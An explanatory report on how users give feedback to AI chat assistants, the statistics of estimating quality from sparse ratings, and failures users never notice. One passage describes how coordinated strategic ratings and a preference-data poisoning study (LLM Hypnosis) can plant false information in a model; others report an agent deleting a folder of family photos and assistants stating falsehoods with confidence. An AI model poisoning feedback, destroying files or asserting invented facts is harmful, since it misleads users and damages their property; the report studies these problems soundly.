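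Users may also doubt that product teams will read their feedback or fix anything. Some of the eBay users felt this way even though they saw the value of their feedback. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI through ChatGPT, only 11% said they had received a follow-up or update. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reason for writing. A brief thank-you message seems to help, as several eBay users said it made them think the company would take their feedback seriously.

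Finally, it can be hard to say what went wrong. "Explaining why is hard," one participant told Sharma and colleagues, and three others agreed. Ready-made categories are meant to solve this, but the eBay staff found labels such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal" unclear. Users doubted that they could tell whether an answer broke copyright or privacy rules. In the essay study, students could give a reason for a dislike, and the researchers recorded reasons for 22 of the 45 dislikes.

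Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles they found into four barriers: the assistant loses track of the user's goal, its claims are hard to check, users struggle to express the problem, and their feedback contains too little detail to act on. Their interface included six aids meant to lower these barriers. For example, users could comment on a highlighted passage or open a side panel where the model prompted them to specify what was wrong. In the comparison with ChatGPT, the 20 participants spent at least 20 minutes writing with each tool.

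With the aids, 91% of feedback messages said specifically what to change, compared with 66% in ChatGPT, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. The share of clearly worded messages rose only from 78% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra feedback took effort, and nine of the 20 participants still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. Participants rated their productivity almost the same with both tools. People in a study will put up with the extra effort for 20 minutes, but it is less certain that they would do so every day.

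Whether users rate a failure may also depend on how serious it is. eBay users who imagined an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs buttons. Some who imagined a harmful answer saw the buttons as a simple vote, so they skipped them and looked for a way to report the problem in a menu or to customer support. The study involved 13 people and imagined problems, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, thumbs data will underrepresent dangerous answers compared with irrelevant ones.

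Further obstacles limit feedback on problems such as bias. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms always had categories for poor output but only sometimes for biased, harmful or offensive content. Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents who had written comments were least likely to pick social or ethical concerns from a list as their main motive.

### Which users report

The best direct evidence on who gives feedback is still Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, but it has serious limits. They questioned 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when only about 15% of American adults had tried the product. They recruited through their own social media accounts, AI forums and a site that pays people to take surveys. More than three quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 34, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. They sought people who had given feedback, so the finding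 that 84% had done so through the interface does not generalize to all users. They acknowledge that the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor those who leave feedback.

Within this group, frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to click thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, with Cramér's V values of 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Commenting also varied somewhat by region (0.19). Otherwise, the demographic groups gave broadly similar kinds of feedback.

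A more recent survey also suggests that frequent users are more likely to give feedback. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked people to evaluate AI chat assistants and compared the 129 who finished the questionnaire with 108 who completed only part of it. Of those who finished, 81% used such assistants daily, compared with 29% of the others. The gap may be smaller for thumbs-up ratings, which take less effort than a long questionnaire. The survey found no significant difference in satisfaction with ChatGPT between the two groups, but only 20 of the partial responses included a score for it, too few to show that heavy and light users are equally satisfied.

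Inexperienced users may be missing from feedback because they don't know they can give it. Sharma and colleagues interviewed five such users, and four didn't know. These users might also struggle most with an assistant that experts find easy.

There is little evidence on how age and language affect who leaves feedback. Younger people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey were slightly more confident that they could judge an AI system, but that doesn't mean they rate more often. The two barriers respondents mentioned most often were language and poor internet connections. However, the survey site invited only people fluent in English, so those with the greatest difficulty were unlikely to take part. To settle the question, a company would have to compare the users who rate its product with those who don't, which it could do from its own logs.

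### People who rate to get a result

Some people rate answers to influence what the system does next. This is often harmless. Among the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who wrote comments, the leading motive was contributing to AI development. It becomes a problem when the rating no longer reflects what the person thought of the answer. A user who wants fewer refusals might mark down every refusal, including those that were clearly right. A seller might have its staff like every answer that recommends its products, or a political group might ask its members to dislike answers it considers hostile.

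The fewer people rate, the easier it is to sway the result. Suppose users react to 0.1% of messages, about the rate at which users of Meta's chatbot left hearts. A million messages then yield 1,000 reactions, and 100 people who cast ten ratings each can match that total. If the average user sends 20 messages, those 100 people are 0.2% of all users. The table shows the effect if all 1,000 of their ratings are negative and 70% of the honest ratings are positive.

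| Honest response rate | Honest ratings per million messages | Positive share before | Positive share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70% | 35% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 70% | 64% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 70% | 69% |

The group would barely affect the overall rating at a response rate of 10%, but at 0.1% it would make a popular assistant look unpopular. Ratings on a narrow topic are easier to distort than ratings of the whole product, because the topic receives only a fraction of the honest ratings.

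Counting each person once reduces the danger. If the 1,000 honest ratings come from 1,000 different people, the group's 100 votes lower the positive share only to 64%. But the rule also discards most of the ratings from diligent, honest users. In the essay study, it would have cut 588 ratings to 259. The rule does little against a large group, and it works only if the company can tell people apart.

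If the company trains on the ratings, strategic votes may affect the model as well as the statistics. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines whether feedback from some users could plant false information in a model that everyone uses. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on preference data after deliberately corrupting a tenth of it. The corrupted data included invented biographies, fake financial news and insecure program code, and the model quickly and stably came to prefer the false information. The researchers describe the result as an upper bound because they inserted these examples into the training data directly, which ordinary users cannot do. The experiment shows that preference training can alter what a model presents as fact, and not only its tone and style, but it did not measure how many votes that would take in a real product, where ratings may be only one of several training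 signals.

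## Estimating the quality of interactions nobody rated

Even if every rating is honest, a company that wants to know how good its assistant is has to draw conclusions about users who left no rating. Suppose users rate 100 of the assistant's 10,000 conversations, and 34 of the ratings are positive. In what share of all 10,000 conversations was the user satisfied?

### What the ratings establish on their own

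If all 9,900 silent users were dissatisfied, the 34 who left positive ratings were the only satisfied ones, or 0.34%. If all the silent users were satisfied, the total is 9,934, or 99.34%. Without further assumptions, the ratings rule out nothing in between. In general, if users rate a share *ρ* of conversations and a share *p* of those ratings is positive, the satisfied share *q* of all users lies in the range

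*ρp* ≤ *q* ≤ *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*).

These limits are called *worst-case bounds*, and the gap between them equals the share of conversations without a rating. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) give the equivalent for star ratings in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. If 1% of users rate a product and give it an average of two stars out of five, the average over all users could be anywhere from 1.01 to 4.97 stars.

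More traffic doesn't narrow the bounds if the response rate stays the same. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. Manski, who worked out the formal bounds in 1989, thinks researchers should accept a wide range if credible assumptions support nothing narrower. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

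The bounds become informative when more people answer. If the company asks 400 randomly chosen users for a rating, 200 reply and 80% of the replies are positive, then between 40% and 90% of the 400 were satisfied, which is still a wide range.

### Two stories that fit the same ratings

The 34 positive and 66 negative ratings could come from a poor assistant whose users are all equally likely to rate, or from a fairly good one whose dissatisfied users rate much more often.

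| | Poor assistant | Fairly good assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 3,400 | 8,300 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 0.41% |
| **Positive ratings** | **34** | **34** |
| Dissatisfied users | 6,600 | 1,700 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 3.9% |
| **Negative ratings** | **66** | **66** |

With *s*₁ for the share of satisfied users who rate and *s*₀ for the share of dissatisfied users who do, the company knows that

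*q* · *s*₁ = 0.0034 and (1 − *q*) · *s*₀ = 0.0066.

That makes two equations with three unknowns, so every value of *q* within the worst-case bounds fits some pair of response rates. The extremes are far-fetched. For example, a quality of 99.34% would require every dissatisfied user to leave a rating. But the company can't rule them out without knowing something about how people rate.

One further number would be enough. If dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then

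*q* = 34*k* / (34*k* + 66).

| Ratio *k* | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied share *q* | 20% | 34% | 56% | 72% | 83% | 91% |

Every correction method has to get *k* from somewhere, or assume a value for it.

### Weighting the ratings

*Post-stratification* weights each topic's ratings by its share of traffic. In the earlier example of cooking and tax questions, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% gives the correct 91.5%. The method assumes that *k* is 1 within each topic.

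In *inverse-probability weighting*, the company estimates how likely each conversation was to get a rating and counts each rating as one divided by that probability. Users rated one in 500 cooking answers and one in 50 tax answers, so each cooking rating stands for 500 conversations and each tax rating for 50. The 171 positive cooking ratings and 120 positive tax ratings then represent 85,500 + 6,000 = 91,500 satisfied users out of 100,000. When the probabilities depend only on the topic, the two methods are the same calculation. Both need some ratings in every topic and need ratings to be missing at random within topics.

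Suppose instead that dissatisfied users in both topics are three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

| | Cooking | Tax | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 85,500 | 6,000 | 91,500 |
| Positive ratings | 171 (0.2%) | 60 (1%) | 231 |
| Dissatisfied users | 4,500 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Negative ratings | 27 (0.6%) | 120 (3%) | 147 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 86% | 33% | 61% |

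Weighting by topic raises the estimate from 61% to 81%. This corrects for tax users rating more often, but the estimate is still about ten points too low. Inverse-probability weighting could correct the remaining error only if the company knew the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users separately.

Finer topics make the assumption more plausible, since users with similar questions may have similar reasons to rate, but they also leave fewer ratings in each topic. Manski considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible outside well-run randomized experiments. Weighting is nevertheless the dominant practice among survey designers, according to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which finds the underlying assumption implausible for voluntary surveys.

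### A test with simulated users

Morandi and Viswanathan, two researchers at Cisco, tested several corrections on data in which every answer had a quality label. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four language model answers scored by GPT-4. They drew 5,000 prompts at random and called an answer good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were good.

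Software then grouped prompts with similar meanings into 18 topics, such as coding help, factual questions and creative writing. The researchers dropped the prompts that resembled too few others to belong to any topic, about half of the total. For each topic, they drew a random response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, then multiplied it by a second random number, the *k* of the formula above, to get the rate for dissatisfied users. In the main experiment, *k* ranged from 1 to 10. The simulated users then rated some answers, and the researchers hid all the other labels.

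Their models are *hierarchical*, meaning they estimate each topic separately but pull topics with few ratings toward the overall average. A topic with three ratings, all negative, therefore doesn't get an estimated quality of zero. The basic version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate. Three others let the two rates differ, with little prior information about how much. The informed version starts from rough estimates that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, but it has no such starting estimate for the quality of the answers.

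In the main experiment, the plain average of the ratings was 26%, which is 36 points below the true quality. Inverse-probability weighting gave 38% and the basic hierarchical model 36%. All four models without prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, three too low and one too high. The informed model estimated 55%, about eight points too low.

The basic model's estimate was also too precise for how wrong it was, with a 95% credible interval (the range that, under the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value) of 33% to 40%. In 50 repeats of the simulation, the basic model's interval never contained the true value, while the informed model's always did. This was partly because the informed model's intervals were wide. In the main experiment, its interval ran from 38% to 72%, which covers both a bad assistant and a decent one.

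The researchers also varied how much more often dissatisfied users rated. The table shows the error of three methods in percentage points.

| Largest possible *k* | Plain average | Inverse-probability weighting | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract says the plain average is off by 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results the error is as low as 2.5 points. The informed model's error is between 4 and 13 points throughout. This is much better than the alternatives when dissatisfied users rate more often, but worse than no correction when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, because the model then corrects for a bias that isn't there.

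Prior knowledge therefore helps a great deal if it is right, and in this test it was bound to be roughly right because the simulated response rates of satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly the average assumed in the informed model. A company would have to find its own values. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating them from the ratings on a dashboard by assuming, for this purpose only, that half of all answers are good. The ratio *k* is then the number of negative ratings divided by the number of positive ones. For the assistant with 34 positive and 66 negative ratings, *k* is about 1.9, and putting the unrounded ratio into the formula for *q* gives a quality of 50%. Any other counts would also give 50%, because the calculation returns the assumption.

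Morandi and Viswanathan deny that their procedure is circular. They point out that their statistical model treats these values as loose expectations that leave room for a different quality, and that a company can keep the values for later versions of its AI system as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. Later changes in the ratings can then move the estimate. This is a fair defense of using the method to follow trends, but the starting level still depends heavily on a guess.

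The test was favorable in other ways too. Simulated users rated 16.7% of answers in the main experiment, whereas the researchers put the usual rate in real products at 0.5% to 5%. The simulated users also never misjudged an answer. And because GPT-4's scores stand in for the truth, the experiment shows whether a method can recover those scores from a biased sample of them, not how good the answers were.

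The production case, in which a correction raised the estimated quality from 34% to 83%, has no outside check either. Morandi and Viswanathan take it from an earlier filing that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), and leave confirmation on a labeled production system to future work. With the informed model's central value of 2.5 for *k*, the estimate from the same ratings would be only 56%. Differences between topics could explain part of the gap, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the estimate depends heavily on *k*.

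### Using the transcripts of silent users

A company usually has the full text of the conversations that nobody rated. Chen and colleagues propose having a language model read all of them and record something related to satisfaction, such as whether the assistant completed the task. The model's labels don't have to be accurate, because the company can use the rated conversations to measure how those labels relate to users' ratings.

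Suppose it marks the task as completed in 80% of the conversations that users rated positively and in 30% of those they rated negatively. Among the 9,900 silent conversations, it marks 70% as completed. If a share *x* of the silent users were satisfied, then

0.8*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.7,

so *x* is 80%. With more than two possible ratings, such as one to five stars, a simple yes-or-no mark no longer yields a single answer, but it still narrows the worst-case bounds. In experiments with real customer-service dialogues and partly simulated data, Chen and colleagues found that such marks made the range about 89% narrower.

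The method assumes that, among equally satisfied users, the mark is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. Unlike topic weighting, this allows for dissatisfied users rating more often. The assumption fails if, for example, blunt people both rate more and write messages that make the conversation look like a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore advise asking the language model about the service, not the user's personality. They also show how to widen the range if the assumption holds only approximately. Chance can also distort the estimate when there are few ratings. The 80% in the example comes from only 34 positive ratings, and if the true figure were 90%, the estimate for silent users would drop from 80% to 67%.

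### Learning from silence on eBay

Researchers faced the same problem with online marketplaces long before chatbots. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins on eBay in 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of the purchases, and 99% of it was positive. At the time, buyers and sellers rated each other, so both could report on how a sale went.

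Sellers left no feedback in about 16% of sales where the buyer left positive feedback, and in 37% of sales where the buyer left none. These figures should be about the same if people skipped feedback only because they couldn't be bothered, and each decided independently. The gap suggests that something about the sale itself kept both sides quiet, perhaps that it had gone badly.

Dellarocas and Wood turned this idea into a system of equations. The two traders in a sale could each leave positive, neutral, negative or no feedback, which gives 16 possible combinations. If traders either report truthfully or say nothing, the frequencies of those combinations are enough to estimate how sales went and how likely people were to report each outcome. These estimates aren't possible if traders may also report falsely in any way they like.

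A buyer and seller may also both stay silent because one is reacting to the other. The researchers therefore built a second model that accounted for who had left feedback first and when. In this model, positive feedback from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers then left positive feedback. Very dissatisfied buyers also became more likely to complain once the seller had left positive feedback and could no longer retaliate.

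By this model's estimate, 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Mildly dissatisfied buyers who had not yet received feedback reported their dissatisfaction less than 3% of the time, so nearly all unreported dissatisfaction was mild. The researchers had no independent record of how the sales went, and any other shared reason for silence would look like dissatisfaction in the model. But a later study of eBay, described in Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), could compare feedback with formal disputes. In October 2011, buyers in the United States left negative feedback on 0.39% of 44 million transactions, while 1% led to a dispute.

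eBay ratings are biased upward, but they can still separate good sellers from bad ones because bad sellers get worse ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that buyers can identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability after 25 transactions.

The eBay method is hard to apply to a chatbot because a chatbot doesn't rate its users. A company could treat the thumbs buttons and annoyed follow-up messages as two independent sources of evidence, but both come from the same person, and someone reluctant to complain in one way may be reluctant in the other. The method fits better where a second person takes part, such as a human support agent who takes over the conversation and can record whether the assistant helped.

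### Learning from repeated reports

Liu and colleagues estimate a reporting rate from duplicate reports of fallen trees. They count the further reports of each tree from its first report until an inspector or work crew arrives or a fixed period ends, then divide the total number of further reports by the total observation time. If 100 fallen trees were observed for ten days each and drew 50 further reports, the rate would be 0.05 reports per tree per day. If people were reporting at the same rate before the first report, a fallen tree would go unreported for an average of 20 days.

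They applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020, mainly through the city's 311 service. For a comparable hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to sidewalks and sewers, which is harder to spot, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighborhoods reported three times as fast as others, and those with more college graduates and higher incomes tended to report faster. A city that sent crews wherever reports came in first would therefore serve those neighborhoods sooner, even without intending to.

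Most chatbot failures happen in private, but some faults, such as a dead link in a standard answer or a server fault, affect many users in the same way. For these shared faults, a company could compare how quickly reports accumulate from different countries or types of account. This method can't measure faults that nobody reports, because the timing starts with the first report.

### Checking a random sample

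The most direct way to find out about silent users' conversations is to read some of them. In a *random audit*, the company draws conversations at random, whether or not users rated them, and has reviewers judge each one. Because chance alone decides which conversations they read, the users' reasons for rating no longer matter. The margin of error for a sample of *n* conversations is about

±1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

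A random sample of 400 conversations has a 95% margin of error of at most 4.9 percentage points, or 3.7 points if 83% of the answers are good. The margin is practically the same whether the 400 come from 10,000 conversations or from ten million. In the simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan, the informed model had far more than 400 ratings, and its interval was still 34 points wide.

An audit also supplies the missing value of *k*. If reviewers find that 80% of the 400 answers are good, and users would agree with them, then the 34 positive ratings came from about 8,000 satisfied users and the 66 negative ones from about 2,000 dissatisfied users. Dissatisfied users were about eight times as likely to rate, or six to ten times allowing for the margin of error. The company can use this ratio to interpret next month's ratings, but it should repeat the audit when the rating buttons or the users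 change.

At five minutes per conversation, reviewing 400 conversations takes about 33 hours, and halving the margin of error requires four times as many. A language model can reduce the amount of human review needed. Suppose it labels all 10,000 conversations and marks 88% of the answers as good. In the 400 audited conversations, it marks 87% as good, while human reviewers mark only 80% as good. The company then subtracts the seven-point difference from 88% and gets 81%. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, requires the human labels to come from a random subset, not from conversations that users chose to rate. If the model's labels usually match the reviewers', the corrected figure is more precise than the audit alone.

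Random audits are poor at finding rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Even if reviewers find no dangerous answers in the sample, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Complaints can come from any conversation, so they may be a quicker way to learn of a dangerous answer, provided that someone recognizes it. Audits also sample only the conversations the company is allowed to read. If users have to agree to share their data, the audit misses those who refuse.

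The reviewers have to recognize a failure when they see one. If a fifth of all answers are wrong and reviewers catch only half of them, the estimated failure rate will be about 10%, however large the sample. A reviewer who can look up the shop's returns policy will do better than one who only judges whether an answer sounds right.

Weighting, hierarchical models and the eBay method estimate what silent users would have said, so they can't detect errors those users didn't notice. All three would count a customer who believes an invented returns policy as satisfied. If a perfect correction showed that 83% of users were satisfied, but one in ten of those had unknowingly received a wrong answer, only about 75% of all users would have received a good one.

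## Failures that users do not notice or do not mention

A *silent failure* is a failure that the user gives no overt sign of, whether or not they noticed it. Some papers call it an invisible failure. A thumbs-down is an overt sign, and so is a correction or an annoyed remark in the chat, even if nobody at the company reads it.

### Four cases

| Case | Example | What the company's log shows |
|---|---|---|
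| The user never notices | An assistant invents a 60-day return period and the customer believes it | A polite conversation with a clear answer |
| The user notices but says nothing | The answer ignores half the question, so the user asks another assistant | A conversation that ends after one answer |
| The user finds out later | A smart speaker sends a private conversation to an acquaintance, who tells the owner | A message that went out normally |
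| Someone else bears the harm | A manager rejects a job applicant because an assistant overlooked a qualification | A thank-you from the manager |

The smart speaker case is real and is among the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. An Amazon Alexa device in Portland recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of it only when the employee told them.

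In the complaint formula, the first case lowers *n*, the share of failures that users notice, and the second lowers *r*, the share of noticed failures that they report. Late discovery is harder to classify, because the failure counts as unnoticed on the day of the conversation, and a complaint emailed weeks later may never reach the people who count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the failure harms someone else, the user may have nothing to report.

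### Why plausible errors are hard to catch

People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the answer. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) asked ChatGPT users how they recognized wrong answers. Most felt they could generally spot them, especially on subjects they already knew. One participant went by whether the wording seemed "weird", which doesn't help when a wrong answer is well written.

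*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, though 12 answers are too few to estimate an error rate. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics caught the model making things up, but only after testing and challenging it, and few users have the knowledge or patience to do that.

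Cautious wording may not make users more careful either. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants tended to think the chatbot was confident whether its answers were worded confidently or tentatively. Disclaimers did not reliably make people want a second opinion.

Users could check what AI systems tell them, but most say they don't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they trusted AI outputs without checking them.

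Users who check answers don't necessarily check the wrong ones, and showing them the model's uncertainty helps only somewhat. With an ordinary interface, participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) verified wrong answers no more often than correct ones. When the interface showed how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made no significant difference.

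An agent's mistake may not appear on the screen. In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analyzed, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. An agent's final report may also look consistent because every later step followed from the same early wrong assumption.

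### Counting silent failures

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest attempt to count silent failures. Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. They excluded immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations.

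Language models labeled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the conversations and marked which of 63 signals they found. Fifty of these concerned the assistant, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and 13 concerned the user, such as correcting the assistant or expressing frustration. Then a model received a short report of those signals, without the conversation, and classified whether the conversation had failed and, if so, whether the failure was visible, invisible or mixed. A failure is mixed if the user reacted to some faults and missed others.

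Potts and Sudhof chose this procedure after comparing three versions on 10,000 conversations. The table shows how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in the second stage.

| What the models saw | Same failure category | Cohen's kappa for category | Cohen's kappa for type of silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Conversation and signal report | 91% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
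| Signal report only | 94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Opus 4.6 then labeled all 100,000 conversations from the signal reports and found failures in 62,557. Of these, 7,632 (12%) were visible, 49,368 (79%) invisible and 5,557 (9%) mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system looking for overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. That is slightly too pessimistic. Users also reacted to something in the mixed cases, so such a system could flag 21% of the failed conversations, though it would miss some of their faults.

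Three types of silent failure were so common that each outnumbered all visible failures. A conversation could belong to more than one type.

- **Walkaway:** the user stops writing before reaching their goal and doesn't say why.
- **Silent mismatch:** the assistant gives a competent answer to a different request from the one the user meant, and neither side remarks on it. A user who wants a speech for a colleague's retirement might get one that suits a close friend.
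- **Confidence trap:** the assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Real-sounding sources and precise details often make the claim more convincing.

Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and many know enough to object.

The assistants in WildChat ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Potts and Sudhof therefore had Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the messages from 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent only one message. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Sonnet 4.6 never drifted off topic, which the old models had done in 74 of the 2,000 answers, but the share of answers that delivered more than the user wanted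 rose from 17% to 28%.

### How far to trust the 79%

In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user sent only one message. A failure in such a conversation is almost automatically invisible because the user wrote no later message that could contain an objection. In conversations with several user messages, the share of failures that were invisible was 50%. The new answers from 2026 are a more extreme case. No user ever saw them, so it was practically certain that most of the remaining failures would be invisible. The drop in failures is still real information about the models.

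Walkaways are hard to identify because users who got what they came for also stop writing. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the conversations directly, they agreed on whether one was a walkaway only 49% of the time (kappa 0.16, little better than chance). With the signal reports, kappa rose to 0.81.

That improvement shows only that the two models apply the definitions alike, because both were then reading the same report, and any mistake in it would mislead both. Agreement was lower in the first stage, where the models read the actual conversations. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the assistant, but 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. The evidence is therefore stronger for visible failures than for invisible ones.

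The study counts as failures whatever Opus 4.6 labeled as failures, and no outside standard settles whether those labels are right. Nobody asked the WildChat users whether they had gotten what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while developing the categories, but they note that thoroughly reviewing even one can take extensive research and often requires AI help.

Even so, the labels would have to be very wrong to overturn the main finding. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were good conversations, the other 24,684 would still make up 65% of all failures, compared with the 13,189 in which the user reacted to something. The invisible share falls below half only if nearly three quarters of the invisible-failure labels are false alarms. Failures that the annotators missed would push the share up. It is reasonable to conclude that silent failures outnumbered visible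 ones in this collection, but not that their share was 79%, and still less that it is 79% in a current product.

The share also depends on who uses the assistant. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a model grade how skillfully people used the assistant in about 27,000 WildChat conversations up to July 2025. They then excluded two large groups of unusual conversations, one apparently generated by someone running an online bot.

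| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 3% | 38% |

The last row follows from the first two. A company that counted only visible failures would think its assistant failed skilled users 13 times as often as unskilled ones, when the true ratio in these data is less than three. Skilled users had more failures partly because they set harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for unskilled users.

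However, some of the pattern is circular. The model rated skill from the same conversations, and it counted pushing back and refining a request as signs of skill. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore more likely both to be rated as skilled and to have a visible failure. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted whether failures were visible after they accounted for conversation length and task difficulty, but this does not remove the overlap in definitions.

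### How well people detect wrong answers

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which answers are wrong, so no annotator has to guess. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 participants seven reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. Two thirds could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

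Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot had been wrong more often.

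These figures probably overstate how easily people accept an ordinary error. The chatbot gave the wrong answers that the problems tempt people to give, and people working without it got more than half of the problems wrong too. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for accuracy and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that this made them far more likely to override wrong answers, though a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Users of a real product seldom learn right away that they have accepted a mistake.

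An assistant can also remove the doubt that would lead someone to check its answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" without AI and 6% with it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Small payments for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but far fewer people said "I don't know" than without AI. The effect also appeared when people saw the advice without asking for it.

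Those experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they don't show how often a normal assistant misleads people. For complaint data, the change in confidence matters most, because someone who feels sure has less reason to look for a mistake, and so to report one, than someone who knows they are guessing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time, which is closer to normal use. Participants overrode its advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was more common, about two thirds of all rejections were mistaken. If each rejection had been a thumbs-down, most would have gone to correct answers. Different interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice but did not make them better at telling whether it was correct.

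Other experiments had more favorable results. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often recognized inaccurate medical advice and trusted it less. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help were mostly cautious, sometimes too cautious. Teams that already had the right answer rarely gave it up for a wrong AI suggestion, though they did so more than 10% of the time when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. These teams formed their own view first, which many chatbot users never do. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when it was wrong, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

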